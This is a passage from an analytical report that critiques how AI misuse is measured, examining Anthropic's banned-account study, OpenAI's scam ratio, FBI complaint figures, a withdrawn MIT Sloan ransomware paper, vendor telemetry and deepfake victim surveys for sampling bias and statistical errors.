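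The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for hacking, chosen because investigators had recorded enough detail to classify the techniques. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and never returned, or whom the company blocked at the first request, would probably have left too thin a record. The study therefore describes hackers who used Claude long enough, and openly enough, for investigators to document their techniques in detail. That might explain why the typical account used 16 different techniques.

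*67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) applied a figure from a study of 832 accounts to every account Anthropic had banned for policy violations over the year. It reported that 67% of them had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the claim would mean that around 970,000 of those had done so, whereas the study found 560 in a year. The headline is also wrong about the sample, because Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity.

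The mistake was avoidable, because Anthropic's short summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says in its opening that the 832 accounts were "just a subset" of those the company banned. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quoted that sentence in full.

The study's other main finding is that risk increased. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase, but the short summary omits this caveat.

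Better detection could have affected the result in two ways. The score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so an improved classifier could raise an account's score even if its owner's behavior hadn't changed. Detection and investigation also determine which accounts get into the sample. Suppose a third of all hacking accounts were medium risk or higher in both halves of the year. If investigators documented 40% of accounts at every risk level in the first half, the sample would show the true figure of 33%. If they then focused on the worst offenders in the second half, documenting 60% of the riskier accounts but only 24% of the others, the sample would show 56%. So the whole increase could come from a reasonable change in investigators' priorities.

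There is some evidence of a real change. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a network, which implies that the hacker has already broken in, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, while its use for building malware and other tools fell by 12%. But these changes are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts, and the typical number of techniques didn't change. The share may have jumped because many accounts had scores near the cut-off for being counted as riskier, and those scores rose by a few points.

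The study also claims that the *number* of people using AI for hacking is growing. Its evidence is a rise in the share rated as riskier, which can't establish growth in numbers. The claim may well be true, but supporting it would require a count of all the hacking accounts Anthropic found in each period and some measure of how hard it looked. Anthropic has also used the results to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users, so if the study is repeated next year, the sample should contain more of them for that reason alone.

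### Spotting scams and running them

OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams, a rare comparison of protective and harmful uses. The report doesn't explain how OpenAI made the estimate or what it counted.

The answer could be very different depending on whether we count users, conversations or messages. Suppose that in one month 3 million people each check one suspicious text in a single conversation, sending two messages, while 10,000 scammers each hold 100 conversations and send 20 messages in each.

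| What is counted | Identifying scams | Running scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 million | 10,000 | 300 to 1 |
| Conversations | 3 million | 1 million | 3 to 1 |
| Messages | 6 million | 20 million | 0.3 to 1 |

The two uses also differ in how easy they are to detect. A person who pastes in a text and asks whether it is a scam reveals the purpose of the request, while scammers, according to OpenAI, mostly ask for simple things like translation. If OpenAI's methods recognised 95% of the checks but only 30% of the scams, a measured ratio of 3 checks to 1 scam would correspond to a true ratio of about 0.95 to 1. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI's methods are much more likely to undercount scams relative to checks than the reverse.

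Even if the estimate is accurate, it implies that scammers use ChatGPT often. OpenAI also reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If "millions" means at least 2 million, and these uses are at most three times as common as uses by scammers, then scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month, whatever OpenAI counts as a use. The two kinds of use also don't cancel out, because a successful check protects one person from one scam, while a scammer can send one generated script to thousands of phones.

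OpenAI and Scripps News soon dropped the "up to" and gave the ratio as a flat three times. In OpenAI's recap of a public event, a staff member says there are three times more scam-detection interactions than attempts by scammers to misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI's evidence does support the claims that a great many people ask ChatGPT about suspicious messages and that some of them were asking about the same scams OpenAI was investigating.

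### What companies gain and lose by reporting misuse

Companies have reasons to find and publish less misuse than there is. They lose customers when they enforce their rules. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors that enforcement could slow revenue growth. A company that searches thoroughly will also report more misuse than a careless competitor, and may look worse as a result.

AI companies also have reasons to publicise misuse. A detailed report shows that the company is vigilant, and a story about hackers achieving remarkable things with a model advertises the model. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, pointed out that Anthropic's September report came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The story also quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who was uneasy about companies deciding what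 counts as unsafe behaviour without democratic oversight. Estimates of prevalence based on company reports therefore depend on definitions of misuse that each company sets and can change.

A company may also have a stake in the subject of a case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. One blamed data centres for rising American electricity prices, and the other criticised US technology policy and was connected to accounts that attacked OpenAI. OpenAI needs data centres, so a report that links criticism of them to China is useful to it. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledges that the public was already concerned about energy prices and that most of the posts got little or no response. It put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. The case is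 probably genuine, but OpenAI's decision to give it a separate report doesn't show that such campaigns are common.

Incentives may also affect how companies describe AI's contribution. In October 2025 OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. AI's progress over those eleven months could explain much of the difference. But OpenAI was also defending the safety of its product, while Anthropic has long argued that AI is becoming dangerous. Each company also chose which cases to describe. Readers can reasonably trust the factual details of a case, particularly where outside security firms have seen the same operation. They have reason to be much more cautious about general claims.

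### Collections built from news reports

Incident databases let outsiders count cases without relying on an AI company, but their contents depend on what journalists find interesting. The OECD's monitor, which mislabelled the count of Grok's images, groups news articles into incidents. Its entry on Anthropic's study, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), logs the whole study as a single incident, so anyone counting entries will find one new case in June 2026 rather than 832 accounts spread over the previous year. The entry's AI-written summary also describes "a surge" in AI-assisted attacks, but a selected sample of banned accounts can't show whether attacks increased.

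*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024), an older Google DeepMind study, ranked kinds of misuse using about 200 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was to manipulate public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money, for example by mass-producing low-quality content (21%), and scams and fraud (18%). The top two goals were only about 12 cases apart, so slightly more press coverage of content farms could have closed the gap.

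Other sources put different kinds of misuse first, mainly because of how their authors found the cases:

| Source | What ranks first | How the cases got in |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues, 2024 | Manipulating public opinion, 27% of about 200 cases | Journalists reported them |
| Deeptrace's crawl, 2019 | Pornography, 96% of 14,678 videos | Two of three searches were for pornography |
| Guru and colleagues, 2026 | Developing malware, 67% of 832 accounts | Anthropic had banned them for hacking and documented them well |
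| OpenAI, October 2025 | Hacking, three of seven case studies | OpenAI chose them |

Newsworthiness explains the first row well. A faked video of a president is public and newsworthy as soon as it appears. A fake nude of a schoolgirl usually isn't reported, because her family wants privacy and editors have legal reasons not to cover it. Suppose that in one year the news covers half of 20 political deepfakes and 1 in 4,000 of 20,000 fake nudes of pupils. A database would then contain ten political cases and five school cases, ranking political deepfakes first even though they were a thousand times rarer.

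Journalists also write less about a kind of misuse, such as cloned-voice kidnapping hoaxes, once it becomes familiar. The number of these hoaxes recorded in the AI Incident Database could therefore level off or fall while the crime spreads, especially if the database's contributors lose interest too. Anthropic's threat reports have the same weakness, because the company deliberately looks for novel cases.

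The preference for newsworthy cases is less of a problem when counting deepfakes that could change the result of a national election. Such a deepfake normally has to reach many voters, and journalists and fact-checkers look hard for fakes of that kind. In 2024, when many of the world's largest democracies voted, the magazine WIRED collected 78 cases of election deepfakes from around the world. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including satire and campaigns' open use of AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in that year's UK general election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around major elections.

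These three figures can't be combined, because one counts reported cases, one viral items and one fact-checked posts. But all three are small, even though people with different interests and methods produced them, which makes it unlikely that large numbers of widely seen AI fakes went unnoticed in the 2024 elections. The figures are much weaker evidence about fakes in private messaging groups or in local races that few reporters cover. They also shouldn't be used as an estimate for 2026, because video generators have improved so much since 2024.

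## Fraud and cyberattack figures

Fraud victims in the US can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), so counts of AI-assisted fraud don't have to depend on what journalists and AI companies choose to publish. IC3's figures are the best official count available. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with reported losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

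### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. Analysts at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels such as the type of crime, but the published definition doesn't specify whether people look for the AI references or software searches for keywords. Either way, the label depends on what victims write and doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI.

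Many victims have no reason to mention AI. Someone who spent months chatting with a fake investment adviser can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Some don't even know that they are being cheated. That was true of 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams whom an FBI operation contacted in 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The label also covers scams in which the criminal may not have used AI at all. A victim might have put money into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot", or might mention that they first learned of the scam from ChatGPT. An author's complaint that an AI company copied a book would count too. Complaints like that might explain why, in the FBI's tables, the 63 copyright and counterfeiting complaints that mention AI are under 3% of that category but account for 38% of its losses.

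Elsewhere in the same appendix, the FBI describes such labels as relating to "the medium or tool used to facilitate crime". By that standard, a fake AI fund would count only if the fraudster used AI to sell it. But the FBI's tables have the heading "AI References", which fits the looser definition.

The FBI believes that its count is too low. Investment complaints mentioning AI involved $632 million, while all investment fraud came to more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap would also exist, however, if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The FBI is probably still right, because these scams consist largely of text conversations, which chatbots can easily produce, but the complaints themselves don't establish this.

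The two errors pull in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. For the 4,356 investment complaints that mention AI, the correction is

AI-assisted complaints = complaints that mention AI × share of these in which the criminal used AI ÷ share of AI-assisted victims who mention it

The percentages in the first two columns are hypothetical.

| Criminal really used AI | AI-assisted victims who mention it | AI-assisted complaints | Share of all investment complaints |
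|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4,356 | 6% |
| 80% | 25% | 13,939 | 19% |
| 80% | 10% | 34,848 | 48% |

In the first row, the errors cancel out, so the published count is correct by luck. None of the rows is absurd, so the complaints are consistent with AI playing a part in either a small minority of investment scams or about half of them.

Average losses can also exaggerate how much AI adds to a scam's profits. Losses average about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, roughly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, losses average $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall, a gap of 22%. For all other crimes the gap is 11%. Even these smaller gaps may have nothing to do with AI, since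 people who lost more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention it.

The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints in the FBI's table add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 complaints (40%) and about $95 million without a type. According to the FBI's notes, every complaint has one crime type, and the AI label becomes available only after someone has chosen that type, so the totals should match. The shares for individual crimes, including the 6% for investment fraud, could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

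Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received, the table lists 16 that mention AI, or 0.4%. This share is almost useless as a measure of AI's role, because a victim sees locked files and a demand for money, neither of which shows whether a chatbot helped write the code. A research paper from the same year put the share at 80.83%, about 180 times as high.

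### The 80% ransomware paper

That figure comes from Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Two of the four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. They counted 2,811 ransomware events and attributed 2,272 of them to "AI-enabled" groups. Based on this count, they wrote in the paper's summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

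The calculation has two steps. The authors labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled, then counted every attack by each of those groups.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Overview by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA overview |
| Akira | 314 | Article warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA overview |
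| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA overview |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's research on an "alleged" AI-powered group |

The second step fails even if all the labels are right. If one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count as AI-driven, just as they would if AI had helped with every one. The method can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't involve examining individual attacks.

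The labels are also poorly supported. Judging by their titles, only the sources for Akira and FunkSec are about attackers using AI. The Akira article is a warning about 2025, so it isn't evidence of what the group did in 2024. That leaves FunkSec, with 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

The denominator, the paper's "total recorded ransomware events", appears to include only attacks by ten groups. A later table in the paper gives the number of attacks by each of these groups in 2024, and those numbers add up to exactly 2,811. The table's heading labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The 80.83% comes from leaving out Play and Medusa, the two groups missing from the list of eight. For comparison, the ten ransomware variants most often reported to the FBI accounted for 56.8% of its ransomware incidents in 2025. If the paper's ten groups had a similar share of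 all attacks, its eight would have carried out about 46% of them, whether or not they used AI.

The paper circulated for months before it drew serious criticism. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* said that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks, and the trade press then made similar claims. SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* called AI "today's norm" in such attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, then dismissed the findings as "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major group as using AI without giving evidence, and that this was untrue of many groups he followed. He also objected that it treated Emotet as AI-driven when, by his account, that malware had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote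 that the authors seemed to count a group if it used AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how they knew that it did. He added that several of the groups had died out before 2023, and one before the first GPT model existed.

The point about defunct groups applies more to the paper's examples than to its count, since all eight groups in the count were active in 2024. But the examples show how loosely the authors used the term. The authors credit AI with LockBit's habit of striking at night, at weekends and on holidays, which attackers can do without AI. They also list WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

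Beaumont went further and wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. That claim is harder to support, because researchers who track a gang see its malware and its victims but would not usually see a member asking a chatbot to fix some code. But the MIT Sloan study claimed to have measured AI use, so it needed to provide the evidence.

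Beaumont also pointed out a connection between the authors' institutions. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Michael Siegel, the paper's first author, as a member. The paper identifies two of its other authors as Safe Security employees, so readers knew that a vendor had taken part, but its title page gives Siegel's posts at MIT and not his advisory role. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says that critics saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the company's board and the company funded the collaboration.

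MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that he and his colleagues were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. AI use may be increasing, but a single percentage can't establish that. The call for a way to measure it is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". The school also removed the 80% claim from its article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, where the editor's note still described the paper as being updated in May 2026.

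Corrections may not reach the people who read the original claim. Pixel Envy found that a TechRadar writer who had covered the claim later reported that it had been discredited, but neither mentioned nor linked to the earlier article.

### What security companies' products record

Safe Security is one of many companies that publish figures on attacks while selling protection against them. These figures usually come from telemetry, the data a company collects from the products its customers run. An email filter, for example, counts the messages it blocks. Telemetry is fast and covers many events, and a security company may well be the first to see a new kind of attack. But telemetry is much less suitable for measuring how common an attack is.

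One of the most quoted phishing figures comes from SlashNext, an email security company. In October 2023 it announced a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and described this as the start of a new era of crime fuelled by generative AI. The figure covers all phishing emails, whether or not AI wrote them, and ChatGPT's launch is only the starting date for the comparison. Siegel and colleagues nevertheless cite SlashNext for the claim that "AI-generated phishing emails" have increased by over 1,000%.

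An increase of 1,265% means that a count has become 13.65 times as large. For a company that counts what its product blocks,

emails blocked = customers × phishing emails per customer × share that the product catches

Suppose a company's customers triple in number, each receives twice as many phishing emails, and an update raises the share of those emails that its filter catches from 40% to 91%. The number caught then rises by a factor of 3 × 2 × 2.275, or 13.65. That is an increase of 1,265%, although the amount of phishing that each customer faces has only doubled. These inputs are invented, and SlashNext may have allowed for such changes. A company could remove their effect by publishing a rate per customer, including only customers it had in both periods and applying the same version of the filter to both.

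Even a careful rate per customer covers only organisations that buy protection. Large firms and banks buy more of it than small shops, and some organisations buy it because they have just suffered an attack.

Percentage increases also hide how small the starting point was, as with the Internet Watch Foundation's 13 videos. If a company that checks identity documents and selfies for banks finds 2 deepfakes in one year and 62 in the next, it can truthfully announce a 3,000% rise. If it carries out 10 million checks each year, detected deepfakes rose from 0.00002% to 0.00062% of checks. A bank deciding what to spend on deepfake detection needs those two shares. It would also want to know how many deepfakes went undetected, which the company can't tell from its own records.

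A filter can recognise an email as malicious from its links or sender, but estimating the share of phishing emails written by AI also requires a separate detector for AI text. Companies seldom publish the error rates that outsiders would need to correct these estimates. Other figures cannot be checked at all. For example, Siegel and colleagues give no source for their statement that phishing and deepfake fraud "linked to AI" rose by 60% in 2024.

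Companies that sell AI-based defences benefit when customers believe that AI-based attacks are common. A company with hundreds of statistics to choose from can encourage that belief without inventing any, by putting the most frightening one in the headline and leaving out the ones that didn't change.

### What investigators of break-ins find

Incident responders, whom organisations call in after a break-in, see the attacks that got past the filters. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google-owned Mandiant during 2025. Attackers got in through email phishing in 6% of the intrusions, down from 14% in 2024. The reported thirteenfold increase in phishing emails alone would have suggested a rise.

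Both figures can be right. Filters stop most phishing emails, and an email that tricks someone out of a bank password usually doesn't lead to a Mandiant investigation. Email phishing's share of intrusions can also fall because other methods grew. If 14 intrusions began with email phishing in each year, but the total rose from 100 to 233, the share would drop from 14% to 6%. Neither SlashNext's clients nor Mandiant's are a random sample, and Mandiant's are organisations that had a serious break-in and could afford to have it investigated. Mandiant's figure is still more useful to a company worried about intrusions, because it covers successful attacks.

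Voice phishing was the second most common way attackers gained access, at 11%. Some of the callers may have used cloned voices, but the figure covers all voice phishing, including calls in which a person simply pretends to be from the IT department.

The most common way in was exploiting a software flaw, at 32%. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts the figure at 31%, based on the company's annual report on more than 22,000 data breaches. Software flaws ranked ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Both results fit Beaumont's argument that ransomware gangs get in by old methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices.

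That argument is limited because an investigator can often establish which flaw let the attacker in, but not whether the attacker used AI to find it. An old method looks the same in these statistics whether or not AI made it faster. Mandiant reports that attackers have increasingly adopted AI for reconnaissance, for deceiving people and for writing malware. It also describes a password-stealing program that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for files. Mandiant is probably right not to put a percentage on any of this.

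Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, with or without AI, but others soon reported it as a figure about AI. Hackread claimed in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* article that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Three days after Verizon's release, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, repeated the claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) also called the breaches AI-related in a headline. The mistake was easy to make because Verizon's release credits AI, right beside the percentage, with cutting the time attackers need from months to hours.

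Verizon's evidence on AI comes from Anthropic, which supplied results from its study of accounts banned for hacking. The blogger jcmunera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts the number of offenders behind these results at 793. Anthropic caught all of them using AI, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of attackers use it.

Verizon, as quoted by CGTN, judged that AI was mainly automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, but warned that this assessment might soon be out of date. Verizon's data and Mandiant's cases are both from 2025, before the latest frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose coding skill caused widespread concern about security. The share of attacks that depend on AI could therefore be much higher by late 2026 than these reports suggest.

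### Loss totals that depend on a few cases

Dollar figures have a further weakness, because a few cases can make up most of the total. *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report*, by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, lists 1,567 deepfake incidents worldwide. Most of them appeared in a single news outlet. The fraud cases break down as follows, with the third and last rows calculated from the others.

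| | Consumer fraud | Corporate fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 289 | 41 |
| Largest single loss | $700 million | $35 million |
| Largest loss as a share of the total | 52% | 47% |
| Total losses | $1.34 billion | $74.9 million |
| Incidents with no loss figure | 83% | 71% |
| Incidents with a loss figure | About 49 | About 12 |

One case accounts for 52% of all consumer losses. If 2026 had the same frauds except that one, the total would fall by more than half, and people would probably misread the drop as a decline in deepfake fraud.

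The totals are also inconsistent. Resemble AI's headline figure for all fraud is $1.28 billion, less than the $1.34 billion for consumers alone. The two columns add up to $1.41 billion.

Resemble AI argues that total losses are probably far greater, because most incidents are reported without a loss figure. A higher total is plausible, but the missing amounts can't be inferred from the known ones. The 49 consumer cases with a figure average about $27 million, and applying that average to all 289 cases gives $7.9 billion. Leaving out the largest case lowers the average to about $13 million and the estimate to $3.9 billion. Both estimates are likely to be too high, since journalists are more likely to learn the amount when it is very large.

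The losses reported to the FBI are also concentrated, but less so. Investment fraud accounts for 19% of the complaints that mention AI and 71% of the money lost. The FBI's $893 million covers only the US, yet it is about two-thirds of Resemble AI's worldwide consumer total. It is far more likely that Resemble AI's tally of news reports misses most AI-assisted fraud than that Americans suffer most of the world's share.

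Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, set out the general form of this problem in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). They were writing about surveys that ask people how much they have lost to online crime and scale the answers up to the whole population:

estimated total loss = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of the losses that respondents report

If a survey samples 1,000 people from a population of 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If that person misremembers, exaggerates or types an extra zero, nothing in the rest of the survey will correct the error.

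This problem is smaller in polls about voting. A respondent who lies about which party they support moves the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because each answer counts as either 0 or 1. A reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit, so exaggerated losses aren't offset by equally large errors in the other direction. Florêncio and Herley concluded that many estimates of cybercrime losses were produced by scaling up the unverified answers of a few people.

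The same arithmetic applies to any new survey of AI fraud. In a survey of 2,000 people that represents 260 million adults, each respondent represents 130,000 people. One respondent who reports losing $20,000 to a cloned voice therefore adds $2.6 billion to the estimate, nearly three times the total losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. The estimate also depends on the respondent being right that the voice was cloned.

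Loss surveys can also come out too low. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 loses $1 million and nobody else loses anything, so the true average is $100 per person. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people would include no victims and report no losses. Most of the others would include one victim and report an average of $1,000, ten times the true figure. The surveys that included a victim would be the ones that made the news.

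Counts of victims are much more stable than sums of money because each victim counts once, regardless of how much they lost. Anyone who needs a dollar figure can at least check how many cases it is based on and recalculate it without the largest. Doing this for Resemble AI's consumer fraud figure gives about $640 million from 48 cases, most of them frauds that a news outlet chose to report.

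## Surveys of victims, offenders and witnesses

Complaints and hotline reports cover only the victims who come forward. Thorn, a US child safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that 62% of those who had not been targeted with such images said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of actual targets had done so. An anonymous survey can count victims who told no one, and can also reach offenders and bystanders, who rarely contact a hotline.

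Pollsters ask about misuse in four ways, and the answers measure different things:

- "It happened to me" estimates the share of people who know they are victims.
- "I did it" estimates the share who are offenders, each of whom may have many victims.
- "I know someone it happened to" measures how far news of the cases has spread.
- "I have seen one" measures how many people believe they have come across a fake.

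### People who say it happened to them

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its panels, with quotas for age, gender and location. The study's best-known figure, the 2.2% cited by Bengio and colleagues, is the share who said that someone had done at least one of the following: made a deepfake pornographic video of them (1.2%), posted or sent one (1.3%), or threatened to (1.2%). It is therefore broader than the share of people whose images someone had faked.

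The figure also covers only videos, and only what happened after respondents turned 18. People who reported an experience with digitally altered images were asked whether these included a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. The figure would leave out a woman whose colleague had used an app to make a fake nude photograph of her.

Looser wording gives much higher numbers. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey by Flynn and colleagues of 6,109 people in the UK, New Zealand and Australia. Of these, 11.3% said someone had created "deepfake and digitally altered" images of them without their consent. That description includes ordinary photo editing.

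Thorn's newest figures for teenagers are in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). In November and December 2025, 4% of 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 said that, as far as they knew, someone had used technology to make deepfake nudes of them. Education Week (2025) reported that 1 in 17, or about 6%, had been targets in the 2024 survey. The difference doesn't establish a decline, because the 2024 survey included people up to age 20 and each figure has a margin of error of at least 1.3 points.

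Estimates from other surveys of young people vary widely. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) reported that 36% of 557 American teenagers had been victims. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) presents household surveys carried out in 11 countries with the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol. In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 said that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

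| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | What counts | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues, 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16–64 | Online | Any digitally altered intimate image | 11.3% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | 16,693 adults | YouGov panels, quotas | Deepfake pornographic video made, since age 18 | 1.2% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 US teens | Opt-in panel, quotas | Naked AI image made without permission, ever | 36% |
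| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 US teens | Opt-in panels, quotas | Deepfake nude made, ever | 4% |
| UNICEF, published 2026 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 per country | Household samples | Sexual deepfake made, past year | 4% in some countries |

### False yeses to questions about rare events

Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey question about something that has happened to 1% of them. All 100 victims say yes, but so do 1% of the other 9,900, because they misread the question, click carelessly or answer as a joke. Those 99 answers raise the estimate to about 2%, and about half of the yes answers are false. If 1% of victims also wrongly said no, the count would fall by only one. As with detectors, this problem is serious mainly when true cases are rare.

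The false-yes rate in a survey can be much higher than 1%. When the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes.

The rarest answers in a survey give some idea of how common false yes answers could be. Only 2% of the teens in Thorn's survey said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Even if all of them were joking, the false-yes rate on that question would be about 2%. If the rate was similar on the question about being a target, roughly half or more of the 4% who said they had been targets were telling the truth.

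In the ten-country study, men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made a deepfake pornographic video of them (1.6% against 0.7%), whereas crawls of pornographic deepfakes find almost only women. Men may be describing private extortion attempts, which crawls would miss. But if careless or joking answers are even slightly more common among men, that alone could produce the gender gap in the survey.

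Attention checks are the easiest remedy. Burson, the research firm that ran Thorn's survey, used trick questions, speed limits and bot detection. These checks remove people who aren't reading the questions, along with some honest teenagers who are in a hurry, but they don't catch people who read the questions and give joke answers.

Follow-up questions work better, because a false story is harder to keep up when an interviewer asks what the image showed, when it appeared and how the victim found out. In the example above, a follow-up that kept 90 of the 100 true cases and only 10 of the 99 false ones would bring the estimate back to 1%, and nine in ten of the remaining cases would be real. Follow-up questions also make the interview longer and more distressing for victims, and they screen out some true cases.

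Criminologists have argued over this trade-off since the 1990s, when Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz asked about 5,000 American adults whether they had used a gun in self-defence. About 1.3% said they had done so in the past year, which implies about 2.5 million uses nationally. The estimate from the government's National Crime Victimization Survey was about 100,000. Its interviewers asked about self-defence only after someone had described a crime against them, so anyone who made up a story of self-defence would have had to make up the crime too. David Hemenway, a Harvard public health researcher, argued that a small rate of false yeses could explain most of the higher figure. Kleck replied that people hide genuine cases from government interviewers. Both errors are plausible, but a false-yes rate of 1% would produce about three-quarters of the 2.5 million.

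### Who answers

Members of an opt-in panel have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the census on age or race, but they can't fully correct for the differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) describes its survey of 1,314 American teens as nationally representative, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. That is the margin for a random sample of that size, but the teens came from opt-in panels.

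Steel's small opt-in survey produced a figure of 36%, nine times as high as Thorn's. The margin of error is only about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference, but two other features of the survey might.

The first possible explanation is who took part. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which came with a copy of the questions, only 967 (11%) agreed. Families already familiar with the problem may have been more willing, but this can't be the whole explanation. If 4% of all 9,098 children were victims, there would be about 364 victims, and nearly all of their parents would have had to consent for victims to make up 36% of the 967.

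The second is careless answering. Of the 936 young people who agreed to continue, 264 gave an age outside the survey's range of 13 to 17. Steel excluded them, but a careless respondent who happened to pick an age in the range could stay in. The questions also had five possible answers, from "I have never done this" to doing it regularly, and four of the five counted as yes, so someone clicking at random would report being a victim 80% of the time. But if the true rate was 4%, about 42% of respondents would have had to click at random to produce the result, which seems too many after Steel's attention checks.

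Some mixture of the two, with a true rate above 4%, could produce the 36%. Steel calls the results a lower bound because they leave out images made by adults and sharing that victims don't know about. These real omissions don't make up for the doubts about who answered. The figure shouldn't be used as a national rate until a survey with better recruitment reproduces it.

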